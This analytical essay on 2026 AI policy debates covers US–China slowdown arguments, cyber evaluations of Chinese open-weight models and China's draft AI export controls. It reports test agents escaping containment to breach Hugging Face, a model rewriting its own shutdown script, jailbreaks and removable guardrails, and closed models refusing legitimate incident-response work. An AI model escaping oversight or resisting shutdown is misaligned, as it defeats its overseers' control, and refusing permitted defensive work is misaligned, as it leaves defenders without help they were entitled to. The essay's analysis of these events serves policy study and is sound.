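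Amodei was open about the interests he wanted to protect, writing that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also supported limits on chip sales to China and stronger measures against distillation, as he had in July. His competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the idea.

American critics also noticed Amodei's commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and called a race among unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. He mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself. His suspicion of Amodei was therefore a reason for stronger public oversight, whereas Andreessen and Sacks had used similar suspicions to argue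 for less regulation.

### Stigler and Sacks in the Global Times

On 18 September, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) concluded that the American executives' real motive was to keep their hold on the market. Its reporters pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion were disclosed. They also cited the company's contracts for computing power, including one worth $45 billion and another worth more than $100 billion over ten years, as signs that it did not intend to slow down.

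They then quoted David Sacks, who had called the proposal "a regulatory capture", and compared it in one sentence to Stigler's theory. Liu Dian of Fudan University added the familiar argument that leading companies can more easily absorb the cost of tests and audits, so a slowdown would hold back their competitors more.

Stigler distrusted regulation in general, but the Global Times applied his theory only to American proposals. It also did not test the theory, which he had tested on truck limits. Liu's point about cost is weak here because Amodei's first two steps apply to frontier companies, not to every start-up. The plan's government support for an agreement among competitors is more suspicious. Companies that agree not to improve their products too quickly have less need to cut prices, and Stigler thought help in fixing prices was one of the things industries wanted from the state.

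Who gains from a limit on the pace of AI progress depends on who follows it. In an invented example, the best American model scores 100 and improves by 20 points a year, while the best Chinese model scores 80 and improves by 25. Without a limit, the Chinese model catches up in four years. If only American companies slow to 10 points a year, it catches up in 16 months. If both sides accept a limit of 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points for as long as the limit lasts. If a chip shortage holds Chinese progress to 5 points a year while the American model improves by 10, the gap grows.

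A slowdown that binds only companies in democratic countries would help their Chinese competitors, so Liu's claim is wrong in that case. The claim is plausible for a worldwide limit combined with chip controls. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

The evidence about Anthropic's conduct has also changed. The contracts were always weak evidence, because Amodei had ruled out a halt to training and a company also needs computers to serve its customers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, had told the Global Times two days earlier that "No company will actually slow down". But Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that both Amodei and Altman later wrote that their companies had slowed internal development, and that Altman said the slowdown had been a real competitive disadvantage.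 If these accounts are accurate, the two companies met the standard that the Global Times had set for them. The timing of the share sale is still a reason for suspicion, since a reputation for safety could attract investors and excuse slower growth.

The Global Times's account of the proposal left out Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. It also left out the Hugging Face break-in, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Yuyuan Tantian and Science and Technology Daily had both stressed in the summer that the attack came from a closed model. The three outlets have different editors, but their readers would have seen the attack treated as a serious danger in August, then Amodei's call to slow down, which was partly a response to it, treated as a commercial tactic in September.

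The final part of the article, headed "China's open approach", offers Chinese models as the alternative. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences called China the "largest and most open supplier" in the global AI ecosystem. The reporters added download figures and mentioned the start-ups' opposition to restrictions. Presenting Chinese models as the alternative goes beyond Stigler's theory. The theory can explain why a rule favours an incumbent, but it does not imply that the excluded competitor is generous, and the truckers whom the railroads wanted to hold back were also in business to make money.

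### From two companies to American hegemony

LeCun and Sacks had accused a few closed-model companies, but by September Chinese commentators were accusing the United States as a whole. Liang Huaixin, a researcher in Beijing, told the Global Times that Amodei's demands revealed a desire to "consolidate technological hegemony".

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) took this argument furthest on 16 September. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had just rejected a moratorium on AI development because America would lose its edge over China, while Amodei wanted to slow development down. The experts Qi interviewed thought both positions came from the same wish to contain China and preserve American dominance.

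Part of this is true, as the Americans concerned say themselves. Amodei and Johnson both want the United States to stay ahead. In a July letter published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton urged the commerce secretary to "deny Communist China the frontier" and limit China's ability to serve customers around the world. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that China's Communist Party is the regime best able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. The company added that it did not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, but that will do little to reassure Chinese developers who cannot buy chips.

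These statements are good evidence that some American politicians, and Anthropic, want to hold back China's AI. The export controls on chips are even better evidence, because officials openly use them for this purpose. But wanting to stay ahead of China doesn't show that a person's fears about AI are false. Amodei could believe that an uncontrolled model and a Chinese lead would both be disasters. Qi's version also counts both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as signs of a quest for hegemony, so almost nothing an American could propose would count against it.

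The two accusations are also hard to reconcile. In the capture argument, a company harms the country by bending government policy to its own interest, while in the claim about hegemony, companies and government work together to increase the country's power. The start-ups opposed a ban because they thought it would weaken American leadership. If they were right, a ban would have been a foolish way to preserve American hegemony, and their letter is poor evidence of a plan to do so. Both claims could be true if officials want dominance and take bad advice from companies that stand to profit, but the Global Times did not make that case.

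The events of the summer also suggest that America was divided. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta opposed restrictions on open models, and the administration backed away from them. President Trump didn't support Amodei in September either. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Trump called Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage and said over the speaker, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

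The larger accusation, of American hegemony, was useful to Chinese writers even though the evidence for it is weak. It let them present even Americans who want to beat China as dissenters, provided that nobody dwelt on what those Americans hoped to achieve.

### The Foreign Ministry and the founders

The Chinese government's response was narrower. On 14 September a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo replied that "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. He objected to the treatment of China as an enemy. In the remarks quoted by Qi and the Global Times, he did not accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its profits, or mention open-weight models or rules that favour incumbents.

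Beijing also seems to have taken the underlying danger more seriously than the Global Times did. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini before the September summit between Xi and Trump that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. After the summit, the two countries announced talks on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. The status of both is unclear, and announcing talks requires little commitment. But Beijing would have had little reason to agree to either if it thought American safety concerns were only a trick to protect market share.

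Chinese founders said much less than the newspapers and focused more on business. Z.ai launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Z.ai's founder lamented on X the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that Z.ai cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, and that its shares rose 33%.

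This was a good sales pitch about reliability, but it wasn't the capture argument, because the government's order had hurt the leading closed-model company and helped an open competitor. The June shutdown is hard to reconcile with the belief that American safety policy serves Anthropic.

By 27 July, Anthropic was the only major American laboratory that had not signed Nvidia's letter. That day Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese open-model start-up 01.AI, wrote that the companies that had not signed were "far more interesting than who did", and tagged Claude. Lee implied an accusation that Gurley made explicitly when he wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy".

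The Next Web found the suggestion that Anthropic was being hypocritical only partly fair. In June, Anthropic had complained that the government was taking a capable model away from defenders even though similar abilities were available elsewhere. That is much like the argument against restricting open models. But Anthropic had asked to keep selling a model that it could monitor and withdraw, which is consistent with opposing the release of weights that nobody can recall, even if that position is also profitable.

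Neither founder mentioned hegemony in these remarks. Both run companies with an interest in attracting foreign users, who are more likely to care about a supplier's price and reliability than about American power.

### Gao Wen's case for development first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Several senior Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. Kanchwala reports that Gao argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or rewrite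 their own goals.

Gao's argument doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Even if Anthropic were a charity, Gao could still think that the benefits of faster progress outweighed the risks, and that China should not slow its own industry without good reason. He has an interest too, as the head of a major AI laboratory in a country that is trying to catch up. But critics can answer his argument with evidence about risks and benefits, whereas a dispute over what Amodei privately wants may never be settled.

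Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, combined the two approaches. He made a mild form of the capture argument, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. In the same session he called for mandatory incident reporting and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He evidently does not assume that rules protect incumbents just because incumbents ask for them.

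Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, raised the best challenge to Gao. He warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gao's plan to restrict only the dangerous systems works if someone can identify them in time. If developers can't do that alone, regulators would need to test models before release and examine how companies train them. The outside evaluators in Amodei's first step are meant to do much of that work.

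## What Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face break-in show about the safety of open weights

The capture argument is strongest if releasing a model's weights adds little danger, because a company that demands safety rules for open models then probably has another motive. If the danger is real, the company may be both self-interested and right. Two events in July 2026 offer some evidence about the danger. Government testers measured how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack computers, and Hugging Face used another Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after closed American models refused to help.

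### The government test of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the leading American models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking.

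The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The second is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench.

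| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that gave the model full power to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps in the network attack. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

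K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer can't do that. A criminal might therefore find K3, which cooperates, more useful than a much stronger model that often refuses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts, but the developer of a closed model can notice those attempts and ban the account.

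CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which would have carried out some of the restrictions on Chinese models that officials were discussing that month. Anyone there who wanted a pretext for those restrictions would have preferred a more alarming result. The mild result made American developers look good, but it made K3 harder to ban.

### A lead of a few months

The longer the American lead lasts, the more reassuring the result is. Also in July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI had put the American lead over China in general ability at roughly eight months.

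AISI treats this gap as time for network defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models, before criminals get similar abilities without the safeguards. Open models are also cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

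Moonshot took the danger seriously enough to limit its next model's hacking ability. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed data about hacking from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

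In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier one. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so about five months after Anthropic restricted this level of hacking ability to selected partners, anyone with enough computers could download a model that had it.

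Moonshot can say it kept its word, because stronger closed models existed by then. But its rule and DeepSeek's release tiers share a weakness. Both compare a new open model with closed ones, whose developers can still cut off a criminal's access. The July test was a good reason not to ban K3, but it provided little evidence about the models that would follow within months.

### A DeepSeek model with and without guardrails

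Government testers in Britain and America might be biased against Chinese models. It is harder to suspect Concordia AI, a safety organisation that wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, of that bias. DeepSeek paid it to test the version of V4 Pro released in August. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no say in the tests or their interpretation, and the fee did not depend on the outcome. A paid evaluator still has some reason to be kind to its client, so its criticisms are more believable than its praise.

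Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 evaluations of the model. Sixteen measured what it can do, 13 how it tends to behave and 7 how well it resists attacks. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. With guardrails it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but without them it broke safety rules much more often.

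When the testers also tried to jailbreak the model, adapting their prompts as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but an attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

The difference is probably larger in practice, because Concordia AI tested the model through an API without altering the weights, and someone who has the weights can fine-tune away the refusals the model learned in training. AISI says this is often easy. Some of the results need caution because the model often recognised that it was being tested, including in the experiment where it rewrote its own shutdown script.

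DeepSeek's model is not unusual. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a separate evaluation, which found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models in ability and far behind them in safety. This is direct evidence against the idea that open and closed models are equally risky and that people distinguish them only out of commercial interest.

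### What happened at Hugging Face

The case for openness also gained evidence that month. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

Hugging Face's AI system for sorting security alerts had detected the intrusion. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, staff first sent it to leading closed models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Anthropic had tightened Fable's screening about two weeks earlier to get the government's shutdown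 order lifted. That may have contributed to the refusals, though nobody has shown that it did.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own computers, so the attack data and the exposed keys never left the company. The model helped them reconstruct the order of events, work out which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours rather than the days such work usually takes.

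A filter that checks only the text of a request can't do much better. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests containing attack code, 900 from defenders and 100 from criminals, and the two kinds look the same. If the filter blocks them all, it stops the 100 criminal requests but also the 900 legitimate ones. To tell them apart, the provider has to know who is asking, for instance by checking security teams in advance and giving them a version with fewer restrictions.

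Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test, before an emergency, a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which gave it a commercial reason to claim more, so its restraint makes its account more credible.

### Why Chinese commentators value the case

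On 27 July the state-run newspaper China Daily used the incident to promote Chinese models. *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026) cited industry experts who saw them as "reliable fallbacks" when closed models reach their limits. The incident suited this message because one American company's closed model had attacked another American company, a third company's closed models had refused to help, and a Chinese open model had done the work. Although American officials had been calling Chinese models a security risk, this one had improved the security of an American business.

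Some retellings give GLM-5.2 too much credit. Cheng wrote that it helped "contain" the incident, and Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face credited it only with the analysis afterwards. But the central point is sound, and people with no stake in Chinese AI made it too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), an American magazine about threats to humanity, warned that assumptions about national origin and strong guardrails could hide which model was more useful for security.

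The break-in shows that guardrails on closed models can hinder defenders and that open weights can be useful for defence. It doesn't show that the defence needed a Chinese model, or even an open one. GLM-5.2 had two advantages: it would process attack code, and it ran on Hugging Face's own machines. The developer of a closed model could match the first by approving defenders in advance, much as Anthropic had done for its Mythos 5 partners. The second is harder to match, because a company has good reason to keep its passwords on its own machines during a break-in.

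Critics of open models worried that GLM-5.2 would also help attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers feared the model would make advanced hacking much cheaper. In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One well-known defence and one well-known attack don't show which use of open models is more common. Attackers rarely publish their methods, and defenders have no reason to announce that a closed model worked normally.

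The break-in doesn't settle whether open weights are safe either. Chinese writers correctly stressed that the attacker was a closed model, which is embarrassing for OpenAI. But the agents escaped during the company's own testing, so neither publishing nor withholding the weights would have prevented it. The incident supports stricter rules for how developers test dangerous models internally. Such rules would apply to closed developers at least as much as to open ones, contrary to what the capture argument predicts.

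### Attackers, defenders and the speed of repairs

Supporters of open weights say that many people can examine an open model and that any organisation can use it to check its own software. Z.ai offered some evidence in August, when it launched GLM-5.3 and said, according to Axios, that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, which runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". Moonshot makes a similar case and adds that open models can help protect older systems that get little attention.

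The opposing argument is that nobody can monitor or recall a released model, so AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A model that finds flaws for a project's programmers will also find them for a criminal, and the two sides disagree about which of them will benefit first.

The harm an open model can do by finding software flaws depends largely on how quickly repairs spread. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in January, and an open model can do the same in June. If the makers of a popular browser use the closed model to fix the flaws in February, and 90% of users have the repair by April, attackers will have little left to exploit by June. A hospital's old scanner that nobody updates will still be exposed in June and may be exposed for years. The hospital could use the open model to find the flaw, but someone would still have to write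 a repair and install it. Defenders therefore have the most to learn from an open model when they are protecting older systems, which also give attackers the most time.

This example assumes that the browser's makers can use the closed model in January. If its guardrails block them as suspected criminals, they lose the five months they had to prepare. The refusals at Hugging Face matter because when closed developers refuse too much, fewer people have repaired their systems by the time open models are released, which makes the release more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI can reduce this problem without a law by giving many more defenders access to their strongest models.

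### Why biology may be different

The biological equivalent of a software fix is a vaccine or drug, which has to be developed, tested on people, manufactured and distributed. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year from the publication of the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Amodei made this point in July. A lead of four to seven months may be enough to protect most browsers, but it is not enough to protect a population. Public scrutiny of a model also helps less in biology, because finding out that the model gives dangerous advice does not make people immune to a pathogen.

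Biological attacks are also much harder to carry out than hacks, because they require materials, equipment and laboratory skill that no model can supply. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model beat expert or other human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory tasks easier to understand. But Le Monde Informatique notes that the results don't show that it could help with every stage of developing a weapon. Open models may therefore make a biological attack only slightly more likely, but one could do far more damage than almost any hack.

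Guardrails also helped most against jailbreaks in biology, so a DeepSeek user who downloads the weights loses the most protection in the area where mistakes are hardest to repair. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions removable guardrails as a concern for both hacking and biology, but most public tests of Chinese models have focused on hacking. The government assessment of K3 did not cover biology, so it does not show that K3 is safe in general.

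A rule could treat hacking and biology differently and still allow the model's weights to be released. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer can remove some dangerous knowledge from the training data and still release a strong model. This had only a modest effect on hacking, perhaps because hacking relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Removing specialised biological knowledge might affect most users less than weakening those programming skills, although it would make the model less useful to medical researchers.

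### How far safety is a pretext

DeepSeek's release rules make it hard to argue that closed-model companies invented the safety concerns about open weights, and Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model makes it harder. Both companies may want to reassure foreign customers or regulators, but that would not explain the real differences that Concordia AI and the government testers found.

A narrower accusation, and one much easier to defend, is that someone can use a real danger to justify a measure that does little about it but removes a competitor. A ban on American companies' use of K3 in July would have fitted that description, because the government's own testers had just found K3 far behind the leading models at hacking, and criminals could have downloaded the weights anyway. The people who asked for such a ban on security grounds deserved suspicion, even if they were sincere.

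By November, K3.1 Pro had reached a level of hacking ability that Anthropic had restricted in June. A ban on American customers would still have missed the attackers. But the case for testing powerful models before anyone releases their weights was stronger than in July, and it would be just as strong if Anthropic had no competitors to fear.

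## China's draft export controls and the limits of official support for openness

Ten days before Xi Jinping urged the world to encourage open source in July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on AI. The draft rules were much less strict on open-weight models than the July reports had suggested, but they would give the government a ready-made way to restrict releases later.

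### What regulators discussed in July

According to the Reuters report, as summarised in Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026), regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance (the developer of the Doubao chatbot) and other large companies to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight. They also considered checking investors in Chinese AI start-ups more carefully. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Z.ai also took part and that the talks covered unreleased models.

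The Financial Times described a different worry, that the West would acquire China's advanced technology and star start-ups. The Commerce Ministry asked companies how to prevent this, according to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The start-up behind the AI agent Manus is a recent example. As the magazine Nanfengchuang recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. China's planning commission prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

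Chinese officials had not settled on any export controls when Gradient Flow published *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Registration would have meant some paperwork for open-weight developers, while the strictest option would have stopped them from openly releasing their most capable models.

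### What the draft covers

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, and invited comments until 15 November. Twelve concern solar power, five biomedicine and 23 AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

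The prohibited AI technologies include systems that generate malicious code and keep altering it. They also include high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category under Chinese law. The restricted technologies include models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, and AI that helps find software flaws.

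Nanfengchuang lists three further tests for large models, any one of which is enough to make a model restricted:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

California's SB 1047 used the first number together with a minimum training cost. Nanfengchuang mentions no minimum cost in the Chinese draft. But the Chinese draft applies only when the technology leaves the country, whereas SB 1047 imposed safety duties on a model whether or not it was exported.

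In answers that CCTV News (2026) published the same day, the ministry's spokesperson said that restricted technology is exported when it moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. Selling access to it through an API, a website, an app or an online software service does not, and neither does putting a lightweight version on a user's own device.

The ministries' draft controls exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies that want to open-source a restricted AI technology in future would get automatic licences or similar treatment, so they could "basically" export it as soon as they reported it. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get the same treatment.

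One part of the plan, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must decide whether its technology is on the list and report the recipient, country, purpose and expected value. Registration also applies to exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

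### A released model and an unreleased one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is over the size limit. Nanfengchuang concludes that the new rules would have no real effect on K3 because Moonshot published the weights in July. It reaches the same conclusion about DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. A university in Jakarta that has downloaded either model can keep using it, and can download it again. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but its weights are closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it for a foreign customer.

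Even K3's exemption is not certain. Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement with each large host, and licensing Chinese technology for use abroad requires registration. If K3 is in the public domain, these agreements are presumably exempt. But large hosts may not use K3 without Moonshot's permission, so it is public only in a limited sense, and neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers specify how restrictive a licence can be before the exemption no longer applies.

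Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max poses a similar problem, because Alibaba released a text-only version and kept features such as image input for the paid one. Nanfengchuang applies the exemption to the open version. If Alibaba installed the full version on a foreign bank's computers, it would be exporting a version it had never published.

If a Chinese start-up had just finished a model with 3 trillion parameters, trained without any core or important data, and had shown it to nobody, the draft would treat the start-up's options very differently from one another.

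| What the start-up wants to do | Does it count as a technology export? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access through an API or app | No | No export licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud abroad | Yes | Probably an automatic licence |
| Install the model on a foreign bank's computers | Yes | An ordinary licence |
| Publish the weights | Yes | An automatic licence |

Under the rules in the last two rows, the start-up has to apply and wait to give the model to one bank in Singapore, but oddly, it gets a licence more or less on request if it publishes the weights. The bank, like everyone else, can then download the same model the next day. Once published, the model is in the public domain and outside the controls.

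It is less clear how the draft would apply to a model that is good at hacking. The draft would prohibit technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, but a strong general-purpose model can do both. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3 while the draft was open for comment. Z.ai had promoted models from the same family for finding security flaws. It could still get an automatic licence to release a future GLM if officials treated the model as a tool for finding flaws, but could not export it at all if they treated it as a generator of malicious code.

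The top-ten test is also vague. Nanfengchuang doesn't identify the ranking, and a model's position can change in a week. The data tests are hard for outsiders to check, because companies such as DeepSeek don't disclose where their training data came from.

The registration form seems designed for ordinary deals, since an open release has no particular recipient or destination. Even so, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had registered and then completed both open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) treats this as a clearance, but *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. The state-linked account wanted to calm the market, but if its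 report is accurate, two open-weight developers got through the new procedure within six days.

### Why Beijing might want the controls

The ministry's spokesperson gave misuse as the first reason for the AI controls, saying that criminals or hostile groups could use automated malicious code against power grids or government systems. The ministry also wanted AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. That worry is credible and explains why malicious code is on the prohibited list.

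Under the draft export controls, the ministries would examine an installation at one known bank more closely than a public release of weights. A government concerned mainly with misuse would do the opposite, because a public release can't be undone. DeepSeek's own policy of December 2026 is stricter, requiring separate approval before the company releases weights.

Protecting know-how explains the details better. Three events trigger registration: selling the rights to a technology, licensing it to a foreigner and selling the company that owns it. All three are ways for a foreign company to acquire Chinese technology, as Meta tried to do with Manus. A private deal can also bring training methods, data and engineers, which published weights do not contain. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade professor Cui Fan said regular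 updates to the catalogue would prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. The solar technologies support this explanation too. The ministry cites their use in aerospace and defence, but China leads the world in solar manufacturing and has a commercial reason to keep the newest methods at home.

Some analysts see the draft as a bargaining chip. Xi had visited the United States weeks earlier, and the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. The trade specialist Wendy Cutler thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The spokesperson said the revision did not target any country, but Nanfengchuang wrote that a control list gave China bargaining chips in international negotiations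 over AI.

The draft is a weak threat to Washington, though, because it barely restricts open weights or APIs, which are what the American start-ups that depend on Chinese models use. It would be a better bargaining tool if Beijing could credibly threaten to tighten it.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. The draft's text supports her reading. The ministry can require registration in new cases by notice, promises to adjust the catalogue as technology changes, and left itself some discretion with the word "basically". It could slow open releases without a new law by taking them off the list of cases that get automatic licences.

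The draft controls are probably meant mainly to protect know-how, with a reserve power over open weights as a useful addition. If Beijing used that power quietly, outsiders might not notice, because a developer could describe a blocked release as a business decision. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max a month after the draft appeared, but the timing does not establish that Beijing intervened. Alibaba had commercial reasons to withhold them, and an automatic licence would have been available in principle.

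### What might change Beijing's mind

Graham Webster had argued in August, two months before the draft, that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He pointed out that Xi's call for openness, which many observers took as a commitment to open weights, was the first of four points in the speech, and that the second was about risk and control. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security. Xi said in 2014 that development was the foundation of security and security the precondition of development, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI put equal emphasis on both. Webster wrote that the government insists on having both even when they conflict.

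He cited the releases that officials had allowed. The government can stop a release by legal or other means, so it must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The releases also brought China commercial and diplomatic benefits.

Webster then asked which risks might outweigh those benefits. He thought a crackdown was unlikely to result from the common concern that open models could help dissidents organise against the Communist Party. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. Developers build some political discipline into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. If discontent were too widespread for the police to contain, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

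Webster took cyberattacks on Chinese targets more seriously. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. He thought this risk could tip the balance towards control but evidently had not yet, and he cited reassuring British and American tests of K3.

That reassurance ended in November, after the draft appeared, when Moonshot published the weights of the much stronger K3.1 Pro. Beijing did not stop the release. It may have trusted Moonshot's effort to limit the model's hacking ability, considered Chinese networks well enough defended, or not reacted in time. A serious attack inside China using a Chinese open model would test Beijing's tolerance of such releases much more than a foreign laboratory's score would.

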